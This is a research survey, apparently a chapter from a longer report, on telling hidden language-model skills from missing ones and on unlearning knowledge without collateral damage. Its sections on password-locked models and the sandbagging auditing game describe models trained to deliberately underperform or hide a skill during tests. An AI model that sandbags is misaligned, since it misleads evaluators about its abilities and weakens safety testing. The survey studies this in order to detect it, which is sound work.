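A developer who wants to keep a composite skill out of a model can't rely on leaving out examples of that combination if the model is taught all the parts and learns to combine other things. Withholding one of the parts looks more effective, since the model without the basics of Countdown gained nothing from its practice on strings. But that works only if the model can't learn the part elsewhere and the developer doesn't need the model to have it.

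## How can a tester tell a hidden skill from a missing one?

A language model that fails a test may lack a component of the skill, have the components but not combine them, or have the whole skill but not show it. Similarly, a pupil who gets every answer wrong on a long-division test may be unable to subtract, may be able to do every step but not know their order, or may know long division but have thought the questions asked for rough estimates.

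Each reading predicts a different response to help:

| Why the model failed | Effect of a better prompt | Effect of a few examples or a little training | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks a component | Little | Little, unless the component is easy to learn | The component |
| It doesn't combine the components | Large if the model can now write out its steps, otherwise small | Often some improvement | Practice at combining |
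| It has the skill but doesn't show it | Large if the tester finds the right prompt | Large | Only a cue |

Elicitation means getting a model to show a skill it already has. It matters for safety because a user might find a prompt that the testers missed.

### Having a skill and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a skill from possessing it. A model exhibits a skill if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the skill if some reasonable prompt makes it exhibit the skill, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the skill. In a test of French vocabulary, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

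A tester using this definition can use one successful prompt to prove that a model has a skill, but can't prove that the skill is missing, however many prompts fail. The definition also excludes skills that appear only after fine-tuning, so it suits models available only through a developer's service better than models whose weights anyone can download and train further.

### Skills locked behind a password

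Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden skills, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. An ordinary test, without the password, shows only the weaker model's ability. Because the researchers knew the models could do better, they could measure how much of the hidden skill a tester could recover without the password.

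Fine-tuning on good answers usually recovered the hidden skill quickly. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives a model much less information than a full solution. Training on one area of mathematics also brought back the others, and training sometimes unlocked skills that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords.

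Poor examples were less effective. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model outperformed that model but often did far worse than it did with the password. Rewarding correct answers without giving examples usually worked for programming, but it went badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever solved the problems, because there was almost nothing to reward. Testers could face the same difficulty with a skill that no human can demonstrate well.

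A password is also an unusually simple way to hide a skill. The researchers trained the models specifically to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the skills easier to recover than ones that stay hidden after ordinary pretraining. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill as models locked afterwards.

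In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team made models sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability), and another team tried to detect it. Training on one correct demonstration again brought out every hidden skill, but a model that wasn't hiding anything could also improve by an unusually large amount after training.

### Measuring the cost of a skill

These experiments suggest a criterion based on cost: if a little training is enough, the skill was hidden, and if it takes a lot, the skill was missing. The number of examples is a crude measure of cost, because some examples tell a model much more than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring information instead. For each of *n* training examples, they record the model's loss on the answer just before it trains on that example. They add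 up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

excess description length = (sum of the losses before training on each example) − *n* × (final loss on new examples)

The result estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed. Suppose two models start by guessing on questions with four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer. Both train on 10,000 examples and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches that level after five examples. The second makes no progress for 5,000 examples and then drops to 0.1 bits at once. The estimate is 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits for the first model and 5,000 × 1.9 = 9,500 bits for the second, although both started and finished with the same loss.

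One example can be enough to reveal a hidden skill if the only problem is that the prompt leaves unclear which skill the tester wants. As Donoway and colleagues point out, "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". A single example shows which kind of answer to give.

When a model lacks many of the concepts a skill requires, the information it gains per example may rise at first, whereas for a hidden skill it falls from the beginning. The rise can happen because the model can't do the task reliably until it has seen every concept. If a task requires ten concepts and each example shows one at random, that takes about 29 examples on average. A model may begin by learning only how to format its answers, which can make early results misleading, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

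*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of weights that training could change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few weights have little room to store a complicated new skill, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

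### When a new skill is just as cheap

The amount of information a model needs to learn a task does not reliably separate a hidden skill from a missing one when the model already has all the skill's prerequisites. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Training on the later task then looked like elicitation, but it had looked like teaching when the model was not prepared this way.

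The researchers take this as evidence that the measure reflects what a model already knows. That seems right, but a model can know the prerequisites for a skill without having the skill. The tester observes that *n₁*, the training needed by a learner that has the prerequisites, is small. It may be small because the model already had the skill or because the last step was easy to learn. Whether the prepared model learned a new skill or showed one it already had also depends on whether the two tasks count as one skill or two.

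When a model learns a skill with little training, a tester can't tell whether the skill was hidden or the model had failed to combine parts it already knew, since small models got much better at combining skills after a few thousand examples. Needing a lot of training is somewhat better evidence that something is missing. But poor demonstrations can also make a hidden skill seem to need a lot of training, as the password experiments showed.

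A tester could give the same small amount of training to the model under test, a model known to hide the skill and a model known to lack it, then see which of the two the tested model resembles. A password-locked model could serve as the one that hides the skill. The models in Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could serve as ones that lack it, because they were trained on text with the medical content filtered out and scored about as well as guessing on medical exam questions. The same comparison helps with unlearning, where fast relearning may be a sign that the model never lost the knowledge.

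### How the budget moves the boundary

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that whether a skill counts as hidden or missing depends on how much effort the tester can make. A language model gives almost any sequence of words some probability, so strictly speaking nearly every answer is possible. They therefore define a model's "accessible support" as what it can produce with limited attempts, computation and training. Elicitation makes answers within this range more common, while creation extends the range.

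Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who allows 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a solution, while one who allows 30,000 has a 95% chance. If training then makes the model reliable, the first tester will probably think training created the skill, while the second will probably have seen that the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

Reward training can make this change look very sudden. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If *p* is the probability of an answer before training, *q* its probability after ideal training, *R* its reward and β the strength of the penalty, then for two answers *a* and *b*

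*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*) = [*p*(*a*) / *p*(*b*)] × e^((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)) / β)

Let *a* be a good answer that starts out 10,000 times less likely than a bad answer *b*, and let it earn one more point of reward:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Good answer compared with bad answer after training |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67 times less likely |
| 0.1 | 2.2 times more likely |
| 0.05 | about 48,500 times more likely |

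The formula only changes the probabilities of answers that the model could already give. Elicitation could therefore explain a jump from almost no correct answers to almost all correct ones. To check, a tester would need to know how often the original model succeeded over many attempts.

### Forecasting a skill before it appears

Fine-tuning can also give some warning of skills that current models don't yet show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill emerge in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it emerge earlier still. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower for stronger models, and fitted the curve

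loss at which the skill emerges = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and the data determine *k*, α and *C*. Extending the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast of when the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four tests, they could predict the point of emergence using models trained with between about a half and a quarter of the compute that the skill required:

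| Test | What it covers | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The forecasts were not completely dependable. On GSM8K, one failed between two that succeeded. They also covered a short range compared with the 1,000-fold increase in compute over which OpenAI had predicted the performance of models that already showed some skill. In another trial, Snell and colleagues forecast that Llama 2 would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast.

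Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning a weaker model helps predict what the next model will be able to do. Fine-tuning may bring out a skill the weaker model already has, or it may speed up learning that further pretraining would have produced anyway. A forecaster can use the resulting curve in either case. However, the method may fail if the skill depends on a component that the weaker model lacks and the fine-tuning examples don't teach. Fine-tuning would then bring no improvement and so no warning, even if the next model was about to learn the component. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that combine many skills.

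### How hard should evaluators try?

A low score on a safety test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit a high one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations and argued that many of those assumptions could not yet be well justified.

Government institutes have since set out how hard testers should try to draw out a model's skills. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. Its testers may give a model tools, choose the best of several answers, or run it inside a program that guides it through a task. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would have. It also adjusts the effort to match the technical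 skill, expertise and computing power of the people it is worried about.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to elicit skills to the level their question requires, which isn't always the maximum. For example, a company that wants to know how a model will serve its customers should test it under ordinary conditions.

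The network also warns that a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt to suit a set of questions, then reports the score on those same questions, may overestimate the model. It describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends keeping the final questions separate. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted its own guidance on automated tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

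According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, developers commonly either prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model or fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. The password experiments support fine-tuning, but only with good demonstrations. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for some dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with weak demonstrations make such tests less conclusive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers check whether it is practical to train models on the kinds of task they use to test for dangerous skills.

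### When one component is missing

Even if a tester elicits every skill a model has, a low score may not last. A model that multiplies large numbers badly may fail at compound interest until someone gives it a calculator. Another may fill in a tax return incorrectly only because the rules changed after its training, and giving it the new rules would fix that. If the other parts of a skill are strong, supplying the weak one can turn a very low score into a pass. Further training or the next version of the model could do the same.

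The network's guidance partly addresses this problem by recommending that testers measure the components of a skill separately. A tester who finds one weak component can then supply it and repeat the whole test. If the score jumps, the original result depended on that component, and the tester needs to consider how easily a user could get it. If the model still fails, something else is missing or the model can't combine what it has. But the guidance covers only automated tests. Other documents cover agents that use tools and studies of how much a model helps people. A developer who followed this guidance alone could measure each component correctly and still not know what the model can do with a search engine or with the help of someone who has the knowledge it lacks.

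## Can one piece of knowledge be removed without disturbing the rest?

Researchers can make a language model stop giving a single fact without much damage to its other knowledge. It is much harder to stop people from working the fact out from the model's other answers, because the model must also lose some of the facts that imply it. Removing a whole subject, such as biology, can also damage other subjects that rely on the same weights, a problem called entanglement.

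### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model knows three facts about an invented family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model keeps. In the paper's example, a developer deletes the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. But a user can still ask the model who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, notice that they are the same man, and deduce the deleted fact.

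The definition uses an idea from logic. Let *K* be the set of facts a model knows and *R* a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". To find the deductive closure of *K*, written Ω(*K*, *R*), apply the rules to *K*, add whatever follows, and repeat until the rules give nothing new. If unlearning removes a set of facts *U*, it has deeply unlearned the target fact *k* when

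*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

In the example, the rule above gives these results:

| Facts deleted | Facts left | Can a user deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child? |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Husband, father | Yes |
| Child, husband | Father | No |
| Child, father | Husband | No |
| Child, husband, father | None | No |

The deletions in the two middle rows are both minimal, because putting back either deleted fact would let the user learn the target again. So there is no single smallest removal, and the developer can't use logic to choose between deleting the fact about Camila's husband and the one about Wyatt's father.

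In a larger family, the supporting facts may themselves follow from other facts. If the model also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila, deleting the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier achieves nothing on its own, because it follows from the first. In the invented family that Wu and colleagues used for their tests, removing one fact could require more than ten deletions. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions.

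Many everyday inferences are looser than these rules, and even the rule about Camila ignores stepchildren. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites form craters too, but most people would guess correctly from them. Deep unlearning blocks only the deductions that the chosen rules cover, so a model may still recover the removed fact by guessing.

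A developer may also want something less than deep unlearning, such as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular article. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares an unlearned model with one retrained without a particular Wikipedia article. It counts a model as knowing a fact if the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to a set of plausible wrong ones. Even the retrained model passes this test for some facts in the deleted article, because it can infer them from shared knowledge or a similar article. An unlearned model meant to behave like the retrained one should therefore keep those facts. Getting rid of them would require removing more than the article.

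### A test on invented families

Wu and colleagues found real collections of facts too incomplete for a test, so they invented 100 people across four generations. They wrote 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then tried to make each model deeply unlearn 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

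They measured success with two numbers. *Recall* is the share of facts in the best-fitting minimal removal that the method deleted. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that removal that the model still knows. The table shows accuracy when recall was at least 80%.

| Unlearning method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| Negative preference optimization | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
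| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Gradient ascent reverses training by raising the loss on the target instead of lowering it. Negative preference optimization is similar but keeps the model closer to its original state. The other two methods first overtrain a copy of the model on the target, then push the original model in the opposite direction.

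Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts in the attempt to remove one. Recall of 80% isn't success either, because a user can still deduce the target unless the method deletes every fact in at least one minimal removal. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy, so the loss came mainly from removing the supporting facts.

Related facts were more likely to be lost. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The three better methods did less damage in the Llama models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights, than in the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better. That is possible, but the four models also differ in design and pretraining.

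### Cutting every route to a fact

A developer who doesn't know which facts support a target can search for them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method and tests it on knowledge of the Harry Potter books in Qwen3.5 (27 billion weights) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The models learned this knowledge in pretraining, so it was closer to what a developer might want to remove than facts from recent fine-tuning.

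For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that both are children of Arthur, or that both are children of Molly. The method looks for such chains of facts by questioning the model and by reading names from its internal activity, which can reveal connections missing from its answers. It then chooses a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose deletion breaks every chain it has found. In this example, the two chains contain four facts about parents, and deleting one from each chain is enough.

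Jialu Wang and colleagues tried three ways of removing 100 facts from each model. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization combined with extra training on facts the model should keep.

| Model | Facts deleted | Forgetting score | Nearby facts with the same answer as before | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
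| Qwen3.5 | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

The forgetting score measures how far the chains of facts behind each target have weakened. It is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if every chain contains at least one fact the model now gets wrong. On Qwen3.5, the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of deleting every supporting fact and did much less damage to nearby facts. On Gemma 4, it also limited the damage, but many chains stayed fairly strong.

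A high forgetting score can also mean the model is broken. When the researchers used gradient ascent to delete every supporting fact from Gemma 4, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.00, but the model scored zero on both the nearby facts and the reasoning test.

The minimum cut also works only on chains that the search finds. The search found at least one chain for 96% of the targets on Qwen3.5 and 93% on Gemma 4, but a single missed chain can be enough to recover a fact. The method became less effective with more targets, as the average forgetting score on Qwen3.5 fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers think this may be partly because the search missed more chains for the additional targets.

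Deleting only the targets gave scores well above zero, even though the score covers only the supporting facts. With gradient ascent, the score on Qwen3.5 was 0.80. Some of the 100 targets may have supported others, so deleting one would have broken another's chain. But the unlearning probably also damaged facts it wasn't aimed at, as it would if the model used the same weights for those facts and the targets.

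### Confining a subject to part of a model

Developers can try to limit such damage in advance by controlling where a model stores a subject. The gradient is the full set of adjustments that training calculates for the weights after each batch of text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set some of these adjustments to zero, a method they call selective gradient masking. To confine biology to one part of a model, they reserve a small share of the weights in every layer and treat the training text in three ways:

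1. On text labelled as biology, the model makes predictions with all its weights, but training adjusts only the reserved ones.
2. On some of the text about other subjects, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to do without them.
3. On the remaining text, training adjusts all the weights as usual.

When training is over, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, and most of the biology should go with them.

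Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without the biology articles. Removing those articles doesn't remove all the biology, because labels are imperfect and articles about other things contain some too. A filtered model stores this leftover biology in its ordinary weights, while masking seems to send much of it to the reserved weights, because they already handle biology. Masking made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

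Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, by adding a separate removable module for each. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model (Anthropic, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*).

In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training text, and did not reduce general performance. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on practical tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not used the method in any of its production models when it described the results. It warned that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate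 them cleanly.

### Six models that differ in entanglement

Researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but this is hard to test because subjects differ in many ways besides entanglement. For example, biology may be harder to remove than poetry because the training text contains more of it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the subject, the training text and the unlearning methods the same and varied only how they trained the model.

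They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they were using masking only to vary the entanglement. To check that this had worked, they compared the models' internal activity on biology articles with their activity on other articles. The two differed more in models with more masking, by three measures, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

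They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, without telling the methods how the model had been trained. To compare the models fairly, they looked at the point where a method had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, and measured how much it had also raised the loss on unrelated subjects:

- With weighted gradient ascent, the damage to unrelated subjects was about 4 times lower in the least entangled models than in the most entangled one.
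- With RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, it was also about 4 times lower. But RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the one with 20% masking did as well as the least entangled ones.
- With weight divergence regularization, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the knowledge to keep, it was about 1.3 times lower. The models' results were close enough for this difference to be chance.

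Medicine, chemistry and earth science are closer to biology, and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. With weighted gradient ascent, damage to these subjects was again about 4 times lower in the least entangled models. RMU showed no clear pattern.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. One likely difference is that masking gathers biology into a few weights, so an unlearning method may do less damage simply because it has fewer weights to change. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking. Still, the result is better evidence than earlier comparisons between different subjects or unlearning methods, and the effect went in the same direction for all three unlearning methods tested.

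### How far the damage spreads

Most evaluations of unlearning use one set of questions on the knowledge to remove and another on general knowledge. They can miss damage to topics in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it as a function of distance:

ripple effect at distance *x* = average drop in accuracy on topics at distance *x* from the removed topic

The researchers took 584 topics from a widely used test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons and ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic. For influenza, the closest articles cover related viruses, herd immunity is a few hundred places down, and unrelated articles, such as lists of films, appear after about 500 places. A language model then wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. People who were shown a topic with one close article and one distant one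 agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of a Llama 3 model. With every method, accuracy dropped most on topics close to the removed ones, and with nearly every method the drop shrank as topics became more distant. It shrank smoothly with one method, ELM, but two others caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on a general knowledge exam had reported only minimal losses. ELM produced nearly the same pattern in four model families, so the spread of the damage seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model.

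Unlearning was also narrower than expected. The models did much worse on the original test than on new questions about closely related topics. The researchers suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. But the new questions come from ordinary encyclopedia articles, so many may be about harmless facts that a good unlearning method should leave alone. The gap is therefore reason to suspect, but not proof, that the unwanted knowledge survived.

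Rinberg and colleagues distinguish two causes of ripple effects. Removing one topic can affect another because the two share underlying concepts, or merely because they appear together in the training text. For example, unlearning one researcher might also suppress knowledge of another who is often mentioned with them, even if their work has nothing in common. Because the benchmark measures similarity between articles, it can't distinguish these causes.

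### Pruning skills that share nothing

In a parity network, the experimenter knows exactly which tasks depend on which. Michaud and colleagues showed in their 16-bit parity experiment how much a network can gain from learning the parts of a task first. They also tried to remove one skill from a network and keep another. For this, they trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three parities of three bits and a composite task that combined them. The families used different bits, so no task in one family helped with a task in the other.

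They then pruned the networks, deleting the units that mattered least for the first composite task. Next, they briefly trained the pruned networks on a composite task to see whether they could recover. This training was too short to learn the task from scratch, so recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

Even when researchers deleted as many units as they could without losing the first task, the networks could often recover some of their performance on the second. The two tasks were entangled although they had nothing in common. The entanglement varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second task completely.

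Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero. They could then delete more units without losing that task, and the networks could no longer recover the other task at any level of pruning.

They also pruned a Llama model with a billion weights to make it specialise in Python code. After further training, deleting randomly chosen parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model doesn't seem to keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of units, although the researchers note that a better pruning method than their simple one might have found more structure.

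### Is some damage unavoidable?

A theorem about image generators implies that, under certain conditions, no unlearning method can avoid disturbing related concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, describe each concept as a region of a model's internal activity. The region for "horse" contains the patterns of activity produced by prompts that lead to pictures of horses. The theorem uses four quantities:

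- κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.
- ε is the highest chance, for any prompt, that the model still draws the target after unlearning.
- γ is the limit a developer sets on the average change in internal activity for prompts about other concepts.
- *L* is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change for each unit of change in the activity.

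The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

For perfect removal, ε is 0 and the limit is at least κ/*L*. So if the target overlaps with other concepts at all, removing it completely must change the model's activity on some of them, and doubling the overlap doubles the minimum change.

The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that small changes in activity cause only small changes in what the model draws. The second is that successful unlearning shifts the activity by at least a fixed amount for every prompt in the target's region. Much of the theorem's conclusion follows directly from the second condition. If a prompt for a donkey produces activity in the horse region, the condition already implies that removing horses will change that activity. Yian Wang and colleagues checked this condition on six methods for removing horses, but a future method might violate it.

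The proof needs a further assumption to convert a share of the horse region into a share of all prompts about other concepts, and the two could be very different. For example, donkeys might overlap with most of the horse region but account for very few of the other prompts. And γ measures changes in internal activity, which don't necessarily make the pictures worse.

In experiments, though, the trade-off was clear. Yian Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion. None of them, on average, both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures and preserved more than 80% of the model's performance on related concepts. Some methods stopped the model drawing a horse when the prompt asked for one, but it still drew horses when the prompt mentioned a jockey at a racetrack. The most thorough method, STEREO, largely prevented this but did a lot of damage:

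| Concept removed | Estimated overlap | Performance kept on related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% |

Not all of this is collateral damage, because the concepts related to "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", which a model that can't draw dogs shouldn't be able to draw either. The estimates of overlap also depend on where and when the researchers measure the activity. The estimate for "castle" rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at an earlier stage of drawing, although the order of the concepts is fairly stable. The researchers tested only objects and animals in image models, so the numbers may not apply to subjects such as biology in a language model.

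Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid the overlap by changing a model only in ways that don't affect harmless prompts. The method records a layer's activity on harmless questions from the same field as the dangerous ones. It then finds the main directions of that activity, which form the columns of a matrix *V*. If *h* is the layer's input and Δ*W* is the planned change to its weights, the change in the layer's output becomes

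Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*h*

where *I* leaves *h* unchanged and *VV*ᵀ keeps only the part of *h* that lies along the protected directions. If *h* lies entirely along those directions, the expression is zero, and unlearning doesn't affect the output.

In four models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the protected directions covered 95% of the variation in harmless activity while taking up only about 8% of the available dimensions on average. This left a lot of room for unlearning, but the results were mixed. Unlearning reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 22.5% to 3.9% in one small Qwen model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in a small Gemma model. Both models kept perfect accuracy on the matching harmless questions.

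### Why entanglement is not conceptual dependence

Whether a model entangles two subjects depends on how that particular model stores what it has learned, even when one subject builds on the other, as biology does on chemistry. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles, so the conceptual links between biology and chemistry were the same for all six. With two of the three removal methods, the damage from removing biology still varied by a factor of about four across the models. In the parity networks, two tasks with no conceptual link were often entangled, to a degree that depended on the random starting weights.

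One subject can also depend on another without being much entangled with it. When a model with removable modules learns from a text on virology, it can use all its general knowledge to understand the text, but training changes only the virology module. What the module learns may therefore depend heavily on general biology, but a developer can delete the module without harming the model's knowledge of general biology.

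Conceptual dependence has a direction. Long division depends on subtraction, so a model could lose long division and still subtract, but without subtraction it couldn't do long division in the usual way. Entanglement has no such direction, because changing weights that two skills share can harm either one. Dangerous expertise often builds on ordinary science. In those cases, the dependence itself doesn't prevent developers from removing the expertise and keeping the science, though the remaining science may make the expertise easier to relearn.

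Better training can reduce entanglement, but it can't stop some facts from implying others. Suppose a model stored every fact about Camila's family in separate weights. A developer could then delete the fact that Wyatt is her child without disturbing anything else, but a user could still deduce it from who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete one of those facts too.

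## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

After unlearning, a little training often restores the lost knowledge, even when the training text contains none of the forgotten answers. Researchers call this relearning. It seems to happen mainly because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in the model's weights. But a model may also relearn something quickly because it kept the prerequisites for it. Researchers can find out how much each cause contributes by comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge.

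### Facts that nobody taught again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran an early test of whether unlearning removes information or only makes it harder to reach. They began with a definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question and *U*(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

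where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the unlearned weights would be predictably different in a world where it dated from 1949, they still contain information about the year.

Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They chose facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. They then trained the model on four-fifths of these facts and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, this training can't teach the model the answers to the test questions. Any answers that return must have stayed in the weights. The researchers measured

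recovery rate = (test accuracy of the unlearned model after this training) / (test accuracy of the original model after the same training)

For facts that a Llama 3 model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, an unlearned model that recovers 88% of that accuracy scores 70.4%. It has regained about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

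The results were different for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, the method that scrambles internal activity, but below 35% after the other two. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so those two methods may have removed most of this information. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same training, so the training itself taught it little or nothing about the people in the test.

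Deeb and Roger also built a case where the knowledge was certainly still in the model. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the removed birth years brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

This kind of test requires facts where learning some doesn't help a model learn the others, so it doesn't suit skills such as programming. Even if none of the knowledge comes back, it may still be in the weights in a form that the training didn't recover.

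Not every unlearned model relearns so easily. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a stronger unlearning method. After the researchers retaught a model two of five forgotten topics, it answered at most 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

### Three explanations

Relearning has three main explanations:

1. The knowledge was hidden. Unlearning stopped the model from giving the answers but left them in the weights.
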